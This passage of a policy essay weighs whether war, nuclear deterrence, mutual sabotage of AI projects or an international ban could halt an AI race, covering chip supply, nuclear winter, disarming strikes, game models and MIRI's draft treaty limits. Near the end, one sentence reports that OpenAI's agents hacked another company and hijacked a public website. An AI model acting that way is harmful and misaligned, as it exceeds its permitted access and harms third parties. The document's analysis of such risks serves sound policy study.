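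Estimates of the delay differ widely. The post cites one report in which other firms need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world output of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things, since a rival could match TSMC's technology long before it matched TSMC's output. A 15-year delay would probably also require the loss of many other suppliers. In either case, laboratories could continue their research using the chips they already had.

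### An attack that destroyed only compute

A model published in 2026 estimates how much time a state would lose if an enemy destroyed its AI chips. It was built to study whether the threat of sabotage could deter a rival's AI project, but the results also help in judging how far a war would set AI development back.

The model starts from a forecast of the world's compute and of the American and Chinese shares. China has about 14% of the total, but in the model its share falls to 9% by the time of an attack, on the assumption that the United States will restrict its supply. The model then sets the level of "effective compute" that a state needs to reach superintelligence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If researchers learn to train the same AI system with half the computation, each existing chip counts as two. Finally, the model removes part of a country's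 compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the required level.

The mildest scenarios involve a single attack on either existing compute or chip production. Harsher ones combine the two, and the harshest adds repeated attacks on new compute as it arrives. The delay is usually one to five years. In every scenario, an attack during the last year before superintelligence delays it by three years or less.

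Much of this is because a country can replace the compute it loses. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, its stock doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 units but leaves chip production alone. If the country still adds the 100 units it had planned for the next year, it ends that year with 110, more than it had before the attack. After three years it has 710 units instead of 800, about two months behind schedule. Attacks on chip production cause longer delays, but they matter less if the country has already installed most of the chips it needs.

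A government can also concentrate the chips that survive. AI companies normally divide a country's compute among themselves, and in the model the leading company uses 37% of its best compute to serve customers. After an attack, the state could give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading project and devote it all to research. In the model, this nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both compute and production. After a weaker attack, the leading project could even have more compute than it would have had without one.

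Algorithms survive too, because researchers remember them and copies exist in many places. Researchers can keep improving them on the remaining chips, so the algorithms need less and less compute while the factories recover. In the model, an intelligence explosion also speeds up this progress. If research depended more heavily on large experiments, the delays would be longer.

All these results assume a working state that is determined to keep racing. It still has its engineers, power stations and suppliers, and if frightened investors stop paying for data centres, the government pays instead. That is a reasonable description of a country after a limited attack on its AI industry, but after an all-out nuclear war a country might have no functioning government and nowhere to buy transformers. The delay would then probably be longer than the estimated one to five years, but the estimate gives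 little basis for saying how much longer.

### A regional nuclear war and the dispute over soot

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would do little direct damage to the AI industry. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, modelled a war in which each side hit the other's cities with 85 warheads about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Industrial output fell by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. These losses would be terrible for both countries, but American and Chinese laboratories could continue their work.

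Climate effects could spread the damage much further. Burning cities produce soot, and a very intense fire can lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it can block sunlight for years. Xia and colleagues (2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the effect on food supplies. *Extinction of the human species* reports their conclusion that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

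Xia and colleagues considered six hypothetical wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Even 5 million tonnes cut the calories in the world's main crops by 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. A larger war between India and Pakistan, which produced 27 million tonnes, cut food production by 30 to 86% in the northern nuclear powers, including the United States and China. The cooling cut production by less than 10% in India and Pakistan because they are closer to the equator. If these figures are right, a war between India and Pakistan could do great harm to the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

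The United States might still be able to feed its population in the smaller soot scenarios, because it grows so much animal feed that giving people half of the human-edible portion could be enough. Countries that rely on imported food, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would be in more danger. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that a sudden loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50 to 100% in many countries.

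The death estimates assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt only a little. Other researchers assume continued trade and a rapid switch to foods such as seaweed and protein grown in tanks, and find that most, perhaps all, of the famine deaths are preventable. Governments often ban food exports in a crisis, so assuming continued trade may be too optimistic.

The larger dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two teams' studies of the same war, fought with a hundred Hiroshima-type bombs. One team expected a global nuclear winter, and the other, led by Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expected none. They disagreed about how much material in the cities would burn, and they added the soot to their climate models differently. The Los Alamos team thinks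 firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. Its critics object that it simulated smoke rising through dry air. Moist air carries smoke higher because water vapour releases heat as it condenses.

Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling from a nuclear war, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, suspects that institutional interests explain part of the split, since severe cooling would make a first strike suicidal for the attacker, but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. The National Academies largely avoided taking a side. They found fire and emissions among the weakest parts of the science and recommended running several models on the same scenarios to see where they differ. Until somebody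 does that, it will remain unclear whether a regional war would barely affect AI development or stop most of it for years.

### An all-out war

Blouin and colleagues also modelled an attack on the United States with 2,030 Russian warheads and assumed proportionally similar damage to Russia. They took the locations of industrial sites from a public map, estimated how many the explosions and fires would destroy, and used seven past disruptions to estimate how much output would fall. In their model, industrial output fell by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide.

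The indirect losses are much larger than the direct ones. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the calculation, in which the explosions destroyed about 3% of the world's industrial capacity but cut output by 24%, because factories that no bomb had touched lost their suppliers. The estimate is based on past disruptions ranging from hurricanes to the Second World War, so applying it to thousands of nuclear explosions goes far beyond the evidence. Blouin and colleagues also left out financial panic, attacks on other NATO countries and damage to electronics from high-altitude explosions, all of which would increase the losses. Production of advanced chips would probably fall more than industrial output as a whole, because it needs so many specialised inputs at once.

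A nuclear explosion high above a country produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that can damage electronics and power equipment over a wide area. In 2008 a US commission concluded that such an attack could bring the economy to a near standstill. The financial system would be especially exposed, and people might have to use cash or barter. Companies now keep copies of their data in several places in case they lose one site, but Stoutland and colleagues point out that the copies are useless without electricity and telecommunications. The economy has become even more dependent on the grid since 2008, partly because of AI.

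A nuclear war could also cause famine. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, crop calories fall by around 90% three to four years after the war, and most countries can keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of the second year. That case assumes 4,400 warheads, more than twice as many as the National Academies' largest case, so it may be too severe. But even a much smaller famine would force governments to put food, fuel and medicine ahead of AI.

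Some people would very probably survive. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions. But rural people would be more likely to survive than city dwellers, so the survivors would lack important industrial skills. AI researchers and chip engineers live mainly in and around large cities.

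### How long recovery could take

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, researchers published more than 30 studies of economic recovery from nuclear war, and Stoutland and colleagues found that most were optimistic. In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum estimated that after a 500-megaton attack, equivalent to tens of thousands of Hiroshima bombs, US national output could return to 80% of its prewar level within nine years. One senior defense official expected recovery within two to four years, "if there are enough shovels to go around". A 1987 review at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that recovery from even a large war could take just a few years.

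Other studies predicted a much slower recovery. In 1982 the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, published an estimate that recovery would take perhaps 40 or 50 years, if it was possible at all. In 1987 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model in which a shortage in one industry could spread to others. They found that even a small attack on the energy industry could lead to mass starvation and leave the survivors in near-medieval conditions for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it impossible to calculate whether the economy would fully recover, because the models of the time could not handle shortages that spread in this way.

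After a nuclear war, people would live on stored food, fuel and spare parts while they tried to restart production. If the stocks ran out before production restarted, the economy would shrink further. Most of the optimistic studies assumed that courts, property rights and markets would still work, and whether they did would matter more than how many factories survived. Germany and Japan recovered well after 1945, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their populations in about ten years, but with help from a rich country that the war had barely damaged. An all-out war between today's great powers might leave no such country to help.

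Even the optimistic estimates are for total output, which could recover long before anyone made an advanced chip again. A country can rebuild its farms, roads and steelworks with fairly simple tools. Advanced chips require purified chemicals, precise optics and thousands of specialised machines from several continents. South Korea's experience suggests how long it can take to develop a chip industry after a war. Samsung began making memory chips about 30 years after the Korean War ended in 1953, with foreign technology and foreign customers. Survivors of a nuclear war would start with more knowledge, from manuals, samples and some experienced engineers, but they would have fewer trading partners. A delay of several decades seems plausible after an all-out war, though nobody has modelled the recovery of the chip industry.

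The research might survive better than the factories. Copies of scientific papers and many AI models exist all over the world, and some of the models need only modest hardware. A government with one working data centre and a power station could use them within a few years of the war. It could not train much larger models until somebody made new chips, and its old chips would gradually fail.

### Would the survivors race again?

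Survivors might decide that competition in weapons had caused the disaster and agree never to repeat it. After the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to promote cooperation, but they also began a nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people and much of its western industry, yet it tested an atomic bomb four years after the war. It still had a strong central government and factories beyond the reach of the German army. Its example shows that a badly damaged state can prioritize one weapon if it is frightened enough.

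A limited nuclear war would probably cause more fear than damage. Each government would know that its rival was willing to use nuclear weapons, and might see a lead in AI as the best protection. Governments that had left AI to private companies might take it over, move the work to secret or fortified sites and spend less time on safety. The post on a Taiwan war predicts similar behaviour if leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting, but adds that enough mutual sabotage could delay AI significantly. Unless the war destroyed most chip production, the likely result is a pause of a few years followed by a more dangerous race.

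An all-out war would almost certainly stop the race for a time, and the countries that resumed it might not be the United States and China. Xia and colleagues expect food supplies to hold up best in Australia and New Zealand, but neither makes advanced chips, and a collapse of world trade would hurt both badly. A larger country that had escaped attack, such as Brazil, might eventually have a better chance of rebuilding an AI industry. It would start with old chips and a damaged world economy, but it would already know what AI could do. If two such countries distrusted each other, they would have much the same reasons to race as the United States and China have today.

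## Could deterrence remove the reason to race?

Nuclear deterrence might prevent an AI-driven military race without any war taking place. It easily passes the first test, coming in time, because the United States, Russia and China already have nuclear weapons. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state with a secure second strike can devastate any attacker, so trying to conquer it would be suicidal.
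2. AI will not make second-strike forces vulnerable.
3. A lead in AI therefore cannot give a state control over its nuclear rivals, and racing for one is pointless.

In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, supported the first premise with present-day examples. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Yet the United States cannot make Russia or North Korea give way on the things they care about most. Winter-Levy said that when two states can destroy each other, the one more willing to risk escalation usually wins a dispute, even if it is weaker.

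The second premise is a prediction about technology, and people who have studied it disagree.

### What a disarming strike would have to do

An attacker would need to destroy nearly every enemy weapon at once. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and a hundred missile trucks, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking all the submarines (0.99^10) and a 37% chance of destroying all the trucks (0.99^100). Its chance of doing both is about one in three, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the chances would be linked, because a sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find them all. A breakthrough could therefore let an attacker destroy the whole force, even though steady improvement would leave some weapons intact.

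Submarines are the hardest targets because they can stay hidden for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests using radar satellites to spot the wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, and laser satellites to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

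Winter-Levy doubts that underwater drones and sensors could track missile submarines well enough to undermine deterrence. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and covering a whole ocean would take an enormous number of them. A navy could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. However, during the Cold War, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. These submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but the US Navy was never able to sink them all at once.

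Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. An attacker would probably bombard the whole area where a truck might be, and that area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 79 square kilometres after five minutes, and about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour. AI that sorts satellite images quickly could therefore let the attacker use far fewer warheads. Crews have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but radar satellites work in both conditions. Crews can still use nets, tunnels and decoys, or drive faster, since doubling their speed quadruples the area. In a war, their country could also shoot down satellites.

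Good missile defences would let an attacker tolerate a few of its rival's weapons surviving the attack. But the defences have less than 30 minutes to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and distinguish them from decoys. Decoys also cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could get better at recognising decoys, although rivals could stage misleading missile tests to spoil its training data. Rivals could also avoid the defences with weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

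An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

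Nobody can say with much confidence how well these networks would resist an AI-assisted cyberattack. An intruder might delay the response long enough for other attacks to succeed. But the attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might interpret the intrusion as the start of a war.

### How large a lead would it take?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could enter a country unseen and sabotage its nuclear forces. The drones are the least convincing part of this forecast, since a machine that small can carry very little fuel or explosive.

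Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept that Aschenbrenner could be right but doubt it. The first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and missiles can work with technology from the 1950s. The weapons are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable. Physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater, however capable the AI listening for it. Goldstein and Salib think people often underestimate AI, but they also warn against assuming it could do anything.

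Pimpale makes a more detailed case, which does not depend on superintelligence or better robots. In this account, a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the leading state. Pimpale gives the example of missile defence. A defender who must spend $10 million on an interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses any spending contest, but wins if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000.

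That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even that looks ambitious, judging by two launch companies. Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace spend about 50% to 70% of their money on research, development and administration, so if AI did all of that for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall further, AI would also have to make parts and assembly much cheaper. Pimpale expects it to, because the price of specialised parts mostly covers design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But an attacker might not need interceptors to be cheaper than missiles if its first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles.

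A threatened state also needs time to respond, and submarines take a long time to replace. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In a scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so ten years bring a century of normal progress. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines first went to sea, detection technology would be 50 years of normal progress beyond the level expected when the class retires.

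Nets, decoys and faster trucks take much less time, and a state can use them even if its AI is far behind. The state would also have some warning if a rival started launching thousands of interceptors or filling the ocean with sensors. Better software for analysing data that the rival already collects would be more dangerous, because outsiders might not know about it. The second premise looks fairly safe if AI advances gradually, but much weaker if one state gains a large lead within months, before the others can adapt.

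A lead in AI could be tempting even if it would not let a government destroy an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal. The US government has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying as many enemy weapons as it can, and supporters of that policy see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A government that thinks this way would value each improvement in AI. Many academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads might disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

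### How threatened states might respond

Building more missiles, silos and submarines would preserve deterrence for a while, but if AI had made the rival's weapons much cheaper, each new silo could cost more than the weapons needed to destroy it.

A state could also make its chain of command harder to disrupt. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch, so an assassination by drone might delay retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could give more people the authority to launch. Other states might build automatic systems that fire unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. That threat might not be credible, because explosions far from any city would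 produce little of the soot that causes a nuclear winter.

These measures protect deterrence but make accidents more likely. Faster missile trucks crash more often, and submarines that avoid radio contact are harder to call back. If more people have launch authority, more people could misuse it or misread a warning. An automatic system could fire because of a fault. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists damage to nuclear deterrence among the reasons not to hurry AI development.

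The danger could begin before anyone had built a working system for finding submarines, because leaders who merely expected one might enlarge their arsenals and plan to launch at the first warning. Their ability to retaliate would probably survive, but only because states had raced to protect it.

### What a lead could buy while deterrence holds

Even a perfectly secure second-strike capability protects only the interests for which a state would credibly risk nuclear war. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with far better AI to win more wars of this kind. If China had that advantage, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

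In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) argues that the advantage would be smaller than this suggests. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. A force that relied on AI would keep losing equipment, so factory output would limit what it could achieve. After a decisive victory, the winner would still have to govern, and the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger. But Weisiger does expect AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and those unprepared for it. A government that cares about Taiwan or Ukraine would find even a modest advantage worth having.

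The Cold War is strong evidence that deterrence does not make racing pointless. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them and kept improving their missiles long after each could destroy the other. Each looked for a way to escape retaliation and feared that the other might find one. Governments today could have the same defensive reason to stay close to the frontier of AI, because a state that fell far behind might not recognise a threat to its submarines until it was too late. Deterrence therefore fails the second test, though it may make the race less likely to end in conquest.

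### When the winner takes everything

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence would not remove the reason to race. Nuclear rivals could wait because each knew it could retaliate. In a race to AGI, the winner might lock the loser out of the loser's own military networks and so remove its ability to retaliate. Each side would then have a reason to deploy its system first, even if it believed the system was unsafe.

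Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical version. Two states are developing AGI. If one deploys it, there is a probability π that the system is safe. The prize is then worth V, and the loser gets a share S of it. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The leader also pays a development cost I. The expected payoffs are:

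Leader: π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: πSV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe harms both states equally, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The leader's advantage is π(1 − 2S)V − I.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment subtracts 10 from the leader's payoff, and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 from both sides' payoffs. If the system has an even chance of being safe and the follower gets none of the prize, the leader can expect −460 and the follower −500. Leading is better by 40, and it would still be better by 40 if the catastrophe subtracted 10,000. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits can expect to survive, so its payoff is 0 instead of −500, and a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to attack.

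But the comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys, which would be better for both. Tan justifies the omission by assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whom Tan discusses, modelled the choice states face before the race begins. They found mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

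The result also depends heavily on the loser's share. If the loser kept 40% of the prize in the example above, the leader's advantage would fall from 40 to zero. A state that still had a secure second strike could probably keep a lot, including its independence. Both the Lowy Institute and Tan assume that AGI would eliminate the second strike, so neither gives an independent reason to doubt the second premise. Their argument still shows what could happen if governments stopped believing that premise.

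### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think superintelligence might break nuclear deterrence (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). They propose a second kind of deterrence, aimed at AI projects, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

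A state that builds superintelligence before its rivals could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

A rival could start by spying on an AI project, then sabotage it by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, the rival could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to prevent. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want states to agree not to try to prevent such attacks, and to make clear in advance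 what they would attack and why.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it threatens to attack first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence. MAIM is meant to stop a project, they argue, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

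A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows about it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a model that had needed far less hardware than its American rivals. A government might miss a similar breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it. If each side feared an imminent attack, both would have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would carry this risk, and that inspections under MAIM could reduce it. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM makes things worse, but it does not show that a government would know when to act.

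Governments also need to agree on what would trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting advanced AI, argues that this is dangerously late. Companies automate research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line, and once research is fully automated there may be little time left. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place.

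Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also think a vague threat can work. US generals have suggested they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But an attack that blacks out a country is obvious, whereas a laboratory that lets AI do slightly more of its research each month may not look very different from its competitors.

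Even successful sabotage might delay a project by only a few years. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached in Iran's nuclear programme. Critics at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and might push it towards safer methods. They also doubt that a government would carry on whatever the consequences. But a government convinced that second place meant subjugation would accept very heavy losses, even if it might abandon an ordinary programme.

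Retaliation is perhaps the most serious problem. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A more limited attack could still start a war, and the need to watch for the right moment to attack could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage a form of self-defence, since a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. They want states to begin with mild sabotage to give a rival a chance to back down. But the rival's leaders might not accept that an attack was self-defence if missiles were hitting their data centres.

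Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version each does best by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. This supports the prediction that states would attack each other's projects, but gives less support to the hope that the threat of attack would make them hold back.

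MAIM could stop at most one part of an AI-driven military race. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to keep adopting AI-enabled weapons and to compete in making chips and drones. They expect the standoff to last only some years, until governments can replace it with a more stable arrangement that relies on inspection. Without that replacement, MAIM would fail the third test.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI industries, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, but not as a way to slow progress towards AGI. Rivals have less reason to attack an industry that can survive the attack. But resilience also weakens the threat MAIM depends on, because a government that expects its project to survive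 sabotage has less reason to hold back.

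## What would a ban on advanced AI forbid?

States could also agree to stop developing more powerful AI and let inspectors check that everyone has stopped. Proposals differ in how strictly they would limit development. A ban forbids development beyond a set limit until governments are confident it is safe to continue. A pause stops development for a limited period. A pacing agreement lets development continue but slows it down or attaches conditions.

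### The most detailed draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is the most detailed draft of a ban. The ban would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. It could last for decades, because it is meant to continue until researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

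Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so the drafters use the amount of computation as a rough guide and set the limits low. The table shows the limits in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft and how long a small cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach them.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
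| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it | 18 days to 5 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 6 months |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

Post-training is further training that improves an existing model, for instance by teaching it to reason through long problems. It probably needs a stricter limit because it builds on the results of a much larger training run.

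These limits are far below what AI companies use. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. Even DeepSeek's R1, which took relatively little compute to train, used about four times what the draft would allow. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones with as much compute as R1.

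A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and they could examine the model during training and stop the run if something alarmed them. Specialised runs, such as those for medicine or safety research, could get separate permission.

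Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a registered facility under international monitoring. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Factories that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or close.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips, ways to train a model across many separate sites, and methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments could place some of this work under review and forbid the rest. As a precedent, MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear research secret as soon as a scientist produced it. Narrow uses of AI would stay legal, including medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, industrial automation and self-driving cars.

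An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, test new models and adjust the limits. Its director-general could change the most important limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council agreed. A state could withdraw after giving a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it did not leave with the means to build superintelligence.

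### Why only sixteen chips?

At full speed an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, but training typically uses only about 40% of that. Sixteen of them therefore manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At this rate, the owner of one unregistered cluster could pass the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would have to run the machines for about five years to reach the outright ban at 10^24 FLOP.

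The draft's low limit on unregistered clusters gives inspectors years to notice a forbidden run. If people could keep 1,000 chips without registering them, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and a data centre with 100,000 chips could do it in about seven hours.

A violator could evade the limit by linking several small clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips, working together with no loss of speed, would take six months instead of five years. In practice, the links between sites would slow them down, but better distributed training methods would reduce that loss, which is a good reason to restrict research on those methods.

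### Why fixed limits stop working

A limit on computation becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times the legal amount today. The margin lasts

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

After that, a developer could train the dangerous model without breaking the limit.

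To keep the same margin, governments would have to lower the limits threefold each year. After four years, the ban would start at about 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would initially start, and the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.2. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so inspectors would by then be dealing with home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research mainly to avoid reaching that point.

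The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The estimate also predates much of the help that researchers now get from AI. If that help raised the rate to tenfold a year, a hundredfold margin would last only two years. But researchers test new methods by training models, so a ban on large runs would probably slow the search for better algorithms too.

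A developer can also improve a model's performance after training it. The model can attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, reason at greater length, or divide work among many copies of itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that such methods can bring models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP up to frontier performance on some tasks. None of this extra computation counts towards a limit on training.

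*AI breakout time*, a forum post, gives another reason to set the limits low. Existing models help to build their successors, so progress speeds up as models approach dangerous capabilities. A state that broke a ban would need less time to reach those capabilities if the ban had allowed models close to them.

The MIRI draft depends on governments acting before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they would have to control who runs it and for what, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also argues. Such a model may exist soon, or may already. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company and hijacked a public website, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Those incidents were not catastrophes, but an agreement signed now would probably need to regulate running models as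 well as training them. If states could not trust any method of monitoring chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because it would end the economic benefits of the models people already use.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. Under this pause, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training.

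Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but running the finished model does not change them. A manufacturer can therefore build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want hardware that becomes obsolete when the next model appears. In the Indian newspaper Mint, three of the paper's authors argue that a pause would make these chips a better investment, because the approved models would stay current for years.

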